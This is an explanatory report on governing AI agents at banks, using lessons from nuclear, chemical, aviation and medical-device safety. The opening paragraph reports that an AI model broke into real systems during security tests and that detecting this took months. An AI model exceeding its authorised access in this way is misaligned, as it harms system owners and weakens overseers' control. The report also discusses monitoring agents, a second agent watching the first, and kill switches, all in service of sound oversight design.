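Keeping logs doesn't solve this, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests. The search didn't cover some transcripts, so staff didn't identify evidence in one from January until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter, had Claude review the 9.2 million that it flagged, and found no other case as serious.

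These cases come from one company, so they can't show how long detection usually takes. A bank has some advantages, since its agents have fewer tools and a wrong payment leaves a trace in the accounts. But Anthropic knows its models far better than a bank that buys them, so a bank shouldn't assume its detection would be quicker.

### Who answers for it

Under Britain's senior managers regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the burden is on the regulators to show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach.

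This gives reports legal weight they would otherwise lack. An executive who received three red reports about the refund agent and did nothing would struggle to argue that they had taken reasonable steps. An executive who arranged never to receive such reports might have the same difficulty, since asking for them is itself a reasonable step.

The executive responsible for an agent might face a case like the one at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a supplier had built and ran, and many lost access to their accounts. Five years later the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not made sure the bank got enough assurance that the supplier was ready. Most agents run on a supplier's model, so the supplier's word that the model is safe is unlikely to be enough.

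The regime has weaknesses, however. A fine that comes five years later can deter a manager, but it is too late to protect the customers involved. Managers can also treat the duty as paperwork. According to the Risk.net commentary, the PRA found that Credit Suisse's London executives discharged their duties over the Archegos business by signing a service agreement with their American colleagues. And people who fear personal blame may soften bad news before passing it up, which aviation tries to reduce through confidential safety reporting. A bank can limit this problem by sending the indicators straight from the logs to the second line, so that the head of cards can comment on the figures but not edit them.

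### What boards understand, and what averages hide

Surveys give only a rough idea of how well directors understand AI, and they mostly predate the wide use of agents. In Deloitte's *Governance of AI* (2025), a survey of nearly 700 directors and executives in many industries, two thirds said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI. In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of financial firms, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% a complete one. Both surveys relied on self-ratings. Boards have probably learned a good deal since, but agents have become harder to understand.

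Directors need to know what the refund agent can do without a person's approval, how much money it could lose in a day, how long the bank takes to find its errors and who can stop it. They don't need to know how a language model works. If a director can't get a plain answer to one of those four questions, that is a problem worth reporting.

A summary can mislead even a well-informed board, because totals can hide harm to one group, as they did in Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation of declined payments. Suppose the agent handles 60,000 disputes a month, nearly all of them honest, with 54,000 in English and 6,000 in other languages. It wrongly refuses about 54 honest claims in English (0.1%) and about 90 in other languages (1.5%). The total of 144 is just under the amber threshold of 150, so the board sees a green rating, although customers who write in another language are 15 times as likely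 to be wrongly refused.

Averages over time can mislead in the same way. If the bank finds nine errors after one day and a tenth after 72 days, the median detection time is still one day, so the table of indicators uses the oldest error instead. Combining several agents into one colour rating is worse, because nine harmless meeting tools can outweigh one failing credit-limit agent.

The hardest problem to spot is an indicator that improves because people are checking less. If officers cut their checks of small refunds from 20 a day to five, they will find about a quarter as many errors, and the agent will seem to be improving. Reports should therefore show the number of cases checked beside the number of errors found.

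## How do nuclear and chemical plants build and count their layers of protection?

A report about a failing agent is most useful if other safeguards limit the damage while managers decide what to do. Nuclear and chemical engineers have spent decades working out how many safeguards a plant needs and how far to trust each one. Nuclear engineers arrange safeguards in five levels and try to keep the levels independent. Chemical engineers estimate how often each safeguard fails and multiply the estimates to decide whether a plant needs another.

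### Five levels in a nuclear plant

A nuclear plant has to control the chain reaction, cool the fuel and contain radioactive material. In a typical water-cooled reactor, four barriers contain the material: the fuel pellets, the metal tubes around them, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. An overheating reactor can break several barriers in turn, so engineers added further levels of protection for the barriers.

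The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets international standards for nuclear safety. This table follows the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by its advisory group that later standards still build on:

| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent faults | Pipes that can withstand much more than normal pressure |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | A system that automatically lowers reactor power when a pump stops |
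| 3 | Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency pumps that inject water after a pipe breaks |
| 4 | Limit a severe accident | Filtered vents that relieve pressure in the containment building |
| 5 | Reduce harm from radiation that has escaped | Evacuation and controls on food |

Each level takes effect if the one before it fails. Early versions of the scheme generally had only the first three levels. Engineers extended it after studying severe accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979.

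A later IAEA technical document gives rough figures for how well the levels should work. The emergency systems at level 3 should be needed no more than once in 100 years at each reactor, and should fail between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 times when needed. At the worse end of that range, they would fail when needed at most once in 100,000 years at each reactor, which is also the generally accepted limit for core damage at new plants.

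That multiplication works only if the levels fail independently. In its design requirements, *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, the IAEA therefore requires the levels to be independent "as far as is practicable". Full independence is hard to achieve. In most reactors, for example, the same system shuts down the chain reaction at levels 2 and 3.

SSR-2/1 also says that having several levels does not justify operating without one of them. If an emergency generator breaks, a plant's operating rules typically give staff a fixed time to repair it before they must shut the reactor down. A bank could adopt a similar rule for the refund agent. If the software that counts denied requests stopped working, managers would have perhaps four hours to fix it before they had to suspend the agent, even if the refund limits and the officers were still in place.

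### Who watches the plant

The company that operates a nuclear plant has the main responsibility for its safety. Under SSR-2/1, people who did not work on the original design must verify the design before the plant starts running. In some countries, a safety engineer also works alongside the control-room staff during abnormal events to give a second opinion.

Operators also review one another. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, they formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which sends experienced staff from other companies to inspect plants. These reviewers know where problems tend to occur, and they have a reason to be strict because a serious accident anywhere damages public trust in nuclear power everywhere. However, the association keeps its detailed findings confidential, and reviewers may go easy on companies that will later review them. Banks have no close equivalent for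 AI agents, and a bank whose agent failed would probably want to keep that from its competitors.

The regulator sets safety objectives, reviews the operator's safety case and inspects the plant. The US regulator has stationed inspectors at plants since the late 1970s, and it rotates them so they don't grow too close to the staff. Having inspectors on site helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they will act on a warning. JPMorgan also had resident supervisors during the London Whale losses.

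The five levels act during an accident. These overseers check beforehand that the levels will work, so they aren't counted among the five. A bank's four control tiers combine the two roles, so they aren't equivalent to four nuclear levels.

### One flood at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant were running, and they shut down automatically. The earthquake cut the power lines to the plant, and the emergency diesel generators started. The reactors still needed power for cooling because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction stops.

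The tsunami began to arrive about 41 minutes after the earthquake. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, put its height at roughly 13 metres and had prepared for less than half that. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* describes how the water stopped every generator except one at Unit 6. The water also flooded pumps, switchboards and many of the batteries that should have taken over from the generators.

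The flood defeated several levels at once:

| Level | What happened at Units 1 to 3 |
|---|---|
| 1. Prevention | The sea wall was too low, and the generators stood where water could reach them |
| 2. Control of abnormal operation | The reactors shut down correctly, but staff then lost most of their instruments |
| 3. Emergency cooling | Pumps lost their power, and the backup cooling later failed |
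| 4. Severe accident management | Workers struggled to vent gas and inject water, and the fuel melted in all three reactors |
| 5. Emergency response | More than 150,000 people left their homes, and dozens of hospital patients died during or soon after the evacuation |

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail at once for the same reason. Another generator in a flooded basement would not have helped. The Unit 6 generator survived because it was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground, and workers used it to keep Units 5 and 6 safe.

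The IAEA had warned in its 1996 report that a flood could cause an accident and also disable the means of coping with it. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres, but the company had not strengthened its defences by 2011. Gil's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi* quotes the IAEA's conclusion that people in Japan widely assumed such an accident was "simply unthinkable". Several public bodies shared responsibility for nuclear safety, and it was not always clear which one had authority.

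Japan set up a new regulator in 2012. Its requirements, in force since 8 July 2013, rest on defence in depth, according to *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter*. The IAEA revised SSR-2/1 to require larger margins against natural hazards, more independence between levels of defence, better emergency power, and connection points for portable generators and pumps. Staff can store portable equipment away from the reactors and use it in accidents that nobody predicted.

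The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2013) concluded that defence in depth remained valid but that countries had to apply it better. Veneau, Ferrier and Barbaud (2017), in *Views on Defence in Depth Implementation*, went further and said the accident had confirmed the concept's merits. That conclusion is convenient for them, because they work for EDF, which runs France's reactors. Their argument, like the defence of the three lines model, could also be used to excuse any failure.

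The industry's record is a better test. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years, while the ceiling for new plants is one per 100,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair because these were older designs with looser targets, and one flood caused three of the five meltdowns. Even so, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on very small calculated probabilities.

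### Counting layers in a chemical plant

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) as a quick way to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. A 1997 conference led to the first book on the method in 2001, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE). *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry* (Kazarians and Busby) describes LOPA as a simpler alternative to a full quantitative analysis.

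Engineers analyze one cause and one harmful result at a time. They estimate how often the cause occurs, then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure. This gives the expected frequency of harm, which they compare with the frequency the company will tolerate.

A safeguard counts only if it is an independent protection layer. AIChE's *Spotlight on Safety* gives three tests for this. The safeguard must be effective, meaning that it prevents the harm when it works as designed. It must be independent, meaning that it works regardless of the initial fault and of whether any other safeguard has failed. It must also be auditable, so that someone can check that it works.

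For example, a fault might stop the cooling of a chemical reactor 0.2 times a year, or once every five years. Pressure builds up, and an alarm tells an operator to stop adding chemicals. The operator fails to respond 1 time in 10. A relief valve should then open, but it fails 1 time in 100. The reactor therefore bursts

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year

or twice in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates only one burst in 100,000 years, this is 20 times too often. The company could add an automatic shutdown system, which must fail with a probability of no more than

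0.00001 / 0.0002 = 0.05

or 1 time in 20.

Engineers grade such systems by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 system fails between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100, a SIL 2 system between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and a SIL 3 system between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The plant therefore needs a SIL 1 system, but not every SIL 1 system is good enough, because one that failed 1 time in 12 would still leave 1.7 bursts in 100,000 years.

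The result also depends on which safeguards the engineers can count. If the alarm used the same faulty sensor that had stopped the cooling, it might never sound, so the engineers would have to leave the operator out of the calculation. The expected frequency would rise to 0.002 a year, and the shutdown system could fail at most 1 time in 200, which requires SIL 2. Primatech, a consultancy, notes that a safeguard may count in one scenario but not in another, and that mistakes about this are common.

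Engineers often neglect the third test. According to *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* (2014), they usually check effectiveness and independence during the analysis, but often ignore auditability until somebody has to do the audit. Testing matters because a shutdown system can break without anyone noticing until the day it should act. For a simple device, the average probability of failure is roughly

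*λT* / 2

where *λ* is the number of hidden failures per year and *T* is the number of years between tests. A device with 0.05 hidden failures a year meets the 1-in-20 target if staff test it every two years. If they stretch the interval to four years to save money, it fails 1 time in 10 and no longer meets the target, although nobody has changed the device.

### What a human response is worth

In the example, the relief valve reduces the risk by a factor of 100 and the operator reduces it by a factor of only 10. Chemical engineers rarely give an operator more credit than that, and even that credit requires a clear alarm that is independent of the original fault. The operator also needs a simple written procedure, practice in following it and enough time to respond, often at least ten minutes. A second operator who watches the same screen usually earns no extra credit, since the same error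 can mislead both.

The nuclear rules are similar. Under SSR-2/1, designers must automate any response that has to be prompt. They can rely on operators only when there is plenty of time and a good procedure, and they must consider how an operator could make things worse. According to the IAEA's 1996 report, people are still valuable because, with enough time and information, they can handle situations that no designer planned for.

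A disputes officer would have to catch 90% of the agent's wrong refunds to reduce them by a factor of 10. The experiments on human review suggest that a 90% catch rate is optimistic. An officer who caught 40% of the errors planted in her queue would have a failure probability of 0.6, so her review would reduce errors by a factor of only about 1.7. A bank should therefore measure its officers' catch rate before giving their review any credit in a risk calculation.

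### Do more layers always help?

The psychologist James Reason compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes open briefly, such as when an operator closes the wrong valve. Others stay hidden for years, such as the placement of Fukushima's generators where a flood could reach them.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that another slice does not always help, because extra safeguards make a system more complex and can interact in ways that nobody expects. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve meant to protect the reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They then turned down the emergency cooling, a second safeguard that had started automatically.

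Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can also happen when every part works as specified. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because the software treated the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. A second identical sensor would have registered the same jolt. Leveson also warns that layers of protection can make people complacent, as they did in Japan before 2011.

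Defenders of layered protection can also point to Three Mile Island, where the containment building kept in almost all the radioactive material despite confusion in the control room. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found that well-trained teams could run complex systems with very few accidents. Reason accepted that his Swiss cheese model was a simplification. He had always included management decisions among the causes of accidents, so some criticisms apply more to how people use the model than to his full theory.

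Perrow's objection is strongest against complicated safeguards. A containment building is mostly a thick wall, and the refund agent's daily cap is similarly simple, so both are unlikely to confuse anyone. A second AI agent that reads the first agent's reasoning and decides whether to stop it is more like the valve and its light, because it can be wrong in ways that mislead the officers. Leveson's objection applies even if the bank keeps its controls simple. When a support agent and a revenue-protection agent work against each other, customers can suffer even though both agents follow their instructions correctly.

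### Counting a bank's controls

The three tests can be applied to a bank too, as long as it chooses one cause and one harmful result. For example, a model update might make the refund agent approve every dispute, and the bank might want to avoid losing more than $50,000 in a day:

| Control | Does it count as a layer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt to stay under $50,000 | No | The faulty model may ignore it |
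| A $50,000 daily cap in the payment system | Yes | It works without the agent, and staff can test it |
| A $200 ceiling on each refund | No | Many small refunds can still add up to more than $50,000 |
| Officers who review refunds over $200 | No | They don't see the small refunds |
| A second agent that uses the same model | No | The update may affect both |
| A supervisor with a kill switch | Perhaps | It needs a separate alarm and enough time to act |
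| Internal audit and board reports | No | They come too late |

The bank has at least seven controls, but only one clearly counts as a layer of protection, though the supervisor might be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10. The controls that don't count can still be useful. Internal auditors can't step in when a bad update starts paying out money, but they can check that the daily cap works, much as an inspector tests a relief valve.

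A bank can't certify a control once and count it in every scenario, because a control that protects against one failure may not protect against another. If the agent starts refusing honest customers, for example, the daily cap doesn't help them. Their best safeguard may be an appeal to an officer who can check the payment records without relying on the agent's summary.

### Where the method breaks down

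Companies estimate how often relief valves fail from decades of tests on many similar valves. Banks have no such records for AI agents, and a supplier may replace an agent's model before the bank has collected much data. In 1996, the IAEA noted a similar problem in nuclear plants, where the reliability of software and some kinds of human error were hard to express as probabilities, and it wanted designers to limit how much such software and errors could affect safety.

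They do this partly by assuming that certain accidents will happen and showing that the plant can cope. The IAEA's *Assessment of defence in depth for nuclear power plants* (2024) describes this approach, which engineers combine with probability estimates. A bank could likewise assume that the refund agent will one day approve every request, and check that the daily cap would hold. If the payment system rejects all 300 test payments that would break the cap, the bank can be 95% confident that the system would let through less than about 1% of such payments under those conditions. This test is practical because a cap is much simpler than an agent.

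Deliberate attackers are a harder problem because they look for cases where every safeguard fails. If officers miss 1 error in 10 and a software check misses 1 in 100, a random error might get past both 1 time in 1,000. A fraudster who knows how to avoid both could succeed every time. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* similarly argues that physical barriers at nuclear sites are not independent, because they all need someone to respond. A fence that delays an intruder for ten minutes is useful only if guards arrive within that time. Similarly, holding a suspicious refund for an hour achieves little if nobody looks at it during that hour.

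The third problem is that some services have no obvious safe state. A chemical plant can often stop, but a nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down. The refund agent can also stop for a while, but 2,000 disputes would keep arriving each day. If each clerk can close 40 a day, the bank needs 50 clerks to keep up. With no clerks, it would start to miss the two-billing-cycle deadline for card disputes after about 60 days. Ten clerks who always took the oldest case first would delay that only until about day 75. Switching off an agent that pays companies' wages might hurt people within a few hours, so the bank would need trained staff and a separate payment route ready beforehand.

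## How do aviation and medicine separate makers, checkers and licensing authorities?

A company that estimates the risk of its own product has a reason to underestimate it. Aviation and medicine therefore split up the work. The manufacturer designs the product, people who didn't make it check it, and a public authority or a body it has approved decides whether it can go on sale. Neither industry has kept these roles fully apart, and in aviation this contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Banks usually decide for themselves when an AI agent is ready, and supervisors examine the results later.

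### How severity sets the standard

Before an airline can fly a new type of aircraft, an aviation authority has to certify the design. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Engineers list the ways each system could fail and class each failure by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. The limits in this table come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and the last column gives the matching level in DO-178C, the industry's standard for aircraft software:

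| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
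| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last limit. The overall aim is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could kill people, each gets a hundredth of that:

(1 / 10,000,000) / 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

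The 100 is an assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 such failures, each exactly at the limit, would be ten times as dangerous as intended.

A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years, so no test could confirm the figure directly. Aircraft engineers instead multiply the probabilities of separate failures, as chemical engineers do. If a hidden fault is present 1 time in 1,000, and a second failure happens once in a million hours, the two should coincide about once in a billion hours. The FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof. With rare exceptions, it also rejects any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, even if the maker calculates that the failure is extremely unlikely.

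A valve wears out, but a coding mistake causes the same error whenever the same conditions arise, so engineers can't easily give software a failure rate per hour. They require more checking instead. Suppose a program issues a refund only if the amount is under $200 and the card matches. At Level C, tests have to run every statement at least once, which one successful refund might do. At Level A, they also have to show that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes at least three tests: a valid refund, one that is too large, and one to the wrong card.

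The stricter levels also require more checks "with independence". Ansys' *What is DO-178C*, a software vendor's guide, explains that someone other than the item's maker must do these checks. The checker can still be a close colleague, so the requirement helps catch mistakes the maker would miss but does little against pressure from their shared employer.

DASA, Australia's defence aviation authority, bases the level of checking on the software's worst credible failure, however many of its other possible failures are harmless. Similarly, the stricter schemes for AI agents don't let low scores offset a critical one.

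### Manufacturers' staff who act for the regulator

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some manufacturers to run units whose employees make certification decisions on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than most outsiders could, and the FAA can concentrate on the parts that are new or dangerous. But the manufacturer pays the employees who make these decisions. At the time of the 737 MAX accidents, about 45 FAA staff were overseeing a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

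A bank's validators also work for the company they check, but they don't exercise a regulator's legal authority, so if they make a mistake, the supervisor has not already approved the result.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. Both aircraft had a new flight-control function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when the nose appeared too high. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

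Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, a class that permits failures 10,000 times as often as the catastrophic class. If Boeing had classed it as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

The lower class depended on an assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The real crews also had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting speed and height warnings.

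Boeing had also changed MCAS after first assessing it. Flight tests led Boeing to let it act at lower speeds, and the most it could move the tail in one activation rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not kept the FAA fully informed as MCAS changed. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Some of the people representing the FAA inside Boeing felt unable to do so freely. In a 2016 company survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

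Regulators had a chance to act between the two crashes. After the first, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. The agency told airlines to remind pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came just over four months after the first. The aircraft returned to service in late 2020 with a version of MCAS that compares readings from both sensors.

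Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires the FAA to approve the individual members of manufacturers' units, penalises managers who interfere with them, and makes manufacturers disclose details of safety-critical systems. It also limits what the FAA can delegate until the agency has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. An expert panel that the law created reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't removed them.

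The FAA's 2024 circular implements another part of the law. If a design relies on the crew, the manufacturer must verify that the warning appears, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly and in time. If any of these checks fails, the manufacturer must change the task or the system. The FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors, so the analysis assumes that a response that passes these checks always works. Chemical engineers are more cautious and rarely count on an operator to respond more than 9 times in 10.

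### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington because its crew misunderstood a landing clearance and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

The FAA set up a safety reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the work. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. Analysts can phone the person who filed a report for details, then remove the names before adding the report to a public database. If they see an urgent danger, they alert the FAA and the industry.

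The FAA won't fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, as long as it involved no crime or accident and the pilot has not been found in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it some other way. It gives up some penalties to learn about errors it would otherwise probably never discover.

Since reporting is voluntary, the database can't show how common an error is. A rise in reports might mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them. Reports can also be incomplete. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the electric controls for the tail. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's maintenance report left out important symptoms, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

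### Approval before sale in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical devices into three classes. Class I includes bandages and other low-risk products, most of which need no FDA review before sale. Most Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, need clearance, which usually requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers of Class III devices, such as pacemakers, must provide much stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness.

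The FDA assigns types of device to classes through regulation, so a manufacturer can't lower its product's class just by describing it more favorably on a form. The owner of an AI agent at a bank has more room to do that. The equivalence test for Class II is a weakness in the FDA's system, because each new device can differ slightly from the one before it, and after several generations the newest may have little in common with the device that regulators originally judged safe. In 2011 an expert committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended replacing this route, partly for this reason, but most AI devices still use it.

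In the European Union, private companies called notified bodies review most higher-risk medical devices. Governments authorise and monitor these companies, but the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. This system failed to catch the French company PIP, which secretly filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone while its notified body continued to certify its quality system. The notified body announced its visits in advance, so PIP had time to hide the evidence. EU rules now require unannounced visits. A bank that hires an outside firm to assess its refund agent could likewise let the firm pick live disputes to examine without warning.

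Approval is also weak evidence of how well a device will work in a particular hospital, because most reviews before sale, unlike the MASAI trial, don't measure doctors and software together.

### Permission to change within limits

Normally, a manufacturer needs a new FDA clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This works for an infusion pump that changes every few years but is awkward for an AI device that its maker could improve every few months with new data.

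The FDA lets makers get permission for certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Covington (2026), a law firm, traces the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. A plan describes the changes, how the maker will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

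Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new brand of scanner. The new version would have to find at least 90% of strokes and clear at least 85% of healthy patients in a test on 1,000 scans that the developers had never seen. (These figures are illustrative.) If it missed either target, the company would keep the old version. The company couldn't use the plan to make the software look for tumours, because that would change what the device is for.

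Under a plan like this, Boeing could not have treated the change in MCAS as routine. The increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees gave the software more control over the aircraft, so it should have led to a new assessment of the potential harm.

### How far regulators have got with AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides AI into three levels. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 cooperates with them, and Level 3 is advanced automation, where the person may be "remotely present, or not present" (EASA, 2026).

 

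EASA's first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025, cover only systems that assist or cooperate with people. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular parts of aviation. In the meantime, EASA applies its AI guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions.

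AI is hard to fit into aviation's existing method because DO-178C requires developers to trace software back to written requirements, and nobody can write a requirement for each parameter in a neural network. In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA acknowledged that requirements may not fully describe how such systems behave, and that model updates may affect them. It still insisted that AI "cannot lower safety expectations". An AI system that can't meet the standard will therefore have to be delayed or used for a less critical function.

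The FDA is considering a more flexible approach. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes rating each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper is not draft guidance and changes no policy.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's summary, gives some of the FDA's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without a doctor ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would also count excessive caution as a failure, because sending everyone to hospital does harm.

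The FDA may test generative AI medical devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that devices would first take standard tests, and the results would then be confirmed with real patients' data or in real clinics. Agents would also be tested on whether they can plan and complete several steps safely. Innolitics adds that these tests would check whether an agent notices when a tool fails and stops to involve a person before doing something irreversible.

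The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch measures only one version while monitoring keeps finding new failures. Device makers, to whom Innolitics sells services, would save money, but early patients would bear more of the risk. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the change will come easily, because the FDA has suggested similar trades before but been reluctant to make them, and some of the monitoring may need new legal powers.

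RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing advice. Covington thinks formal guidance could still be several steps away. But the FDA has already cleared a device from UpDoc that uses a language model. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician. The refund agent has a similar design, with payment limits set in code.

### What banks gain and lose by doing it differently

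Financial regulators approve some models in advance, including those that large banks use to calculate their capital, but they rarely do so for AI agents. A bank can therefore fix a faulty prompt the same afternoon, whereas FDA clearance through the equivalence route often takes around five months. If a supplier released a new model every three months, a bank that waited five months for each approval would always be at least one release behind.

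Approving every agent would also take a lot of staff. Suppose 200 firms each ran 50 agents and updated each one four times a year. Including initial approvals, the regulator would have to do 50,000 reviews in the first year. At 40 hours each, that would take about 1,100 full-time reviewers. If it reviewed only the 5% of agents that could do the most harm, it would need about 56.

The bank's customers bear the risk of a faster launch. An outside review beforehand could catch an error present at launch, such as the wrong bereavement policy in Air Canada's chatbot, before it affects anyone. Supervision after launch usually finds such an error only once some people have lost money. But approval can also create false confidence, as it did with MCAS, so a supervisor would still need the power to suspend an approved agent quickly.

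Aviation investigators also publish their findings, so any airline or regulator can learn from an accident. Indonesian investigators released a preliminary report on the Lion Air crash within a month. British regulators published their notices about Citigroup's $444 billion order two years after the event. Most findings from bank examinations are never published, and American banks generally can't publish their own examination reports. Confidentiality makes it easier for a bank to be frank with its supervisor, and publishing a weakness could help attackers or frighten depositors. But it also means that one bank may repeat an error that a supervisor has already seen at another.

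The Federal Reserve made an exception after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. Seven weeks later, it published a detailed review of its supervision of the bank, including material that would normally stay confidential. Supervisors could publish similar reviews of serious agent failures, leaving out customers' details and any weakness that other banks had not yet fixed.

Banks share some data through ORX, an association of financial firms that collects anonymised records of operational losses, generally those of at least €20,000. These records help a bank estimate how much it might lose in a bad year. They wouldn't include the 130 refunds that the payment system blocked after a faulty model update, because nobody lost any money. In aviation, a pilot would report a near miss of this kind.

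### What a bank could borrow

The predetermined change control plan is probably the most useful of these practices for agents that change every few months. A bank can write one without asking a regulator. The plan for the refund agent could allow a new version of the same supplier's model if the agent's tools, limits and purpose stayed the same. Any new tool or higher refund limit would need a full assessment.

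The plan also needs a pass mark. Suppose the current model gets 1% of disputes wrong, and the bank tests each new one on 3,000 old disputes with known outcomes. It might allow up to 40 errors:

| True error rate of the new model | Errors expected in 3,000 disputes | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | About 97% |
| 1.5% | 45 | About 25% |
| 2% | 60 | Under 1% |

The test would almost always stop a model that made twice as many errors, but a model that made 50% more would pass about one time in four. More test cases would help. The bank should also compare every new version with the one it originally approved. If it compared each version only with the last and allowed errors to rise by 20% each time, the error rate could double after four updates. The bank also needs the supplier to promise to keep the old model available for a while, because it can't go back to a model the supplier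 has switched off.

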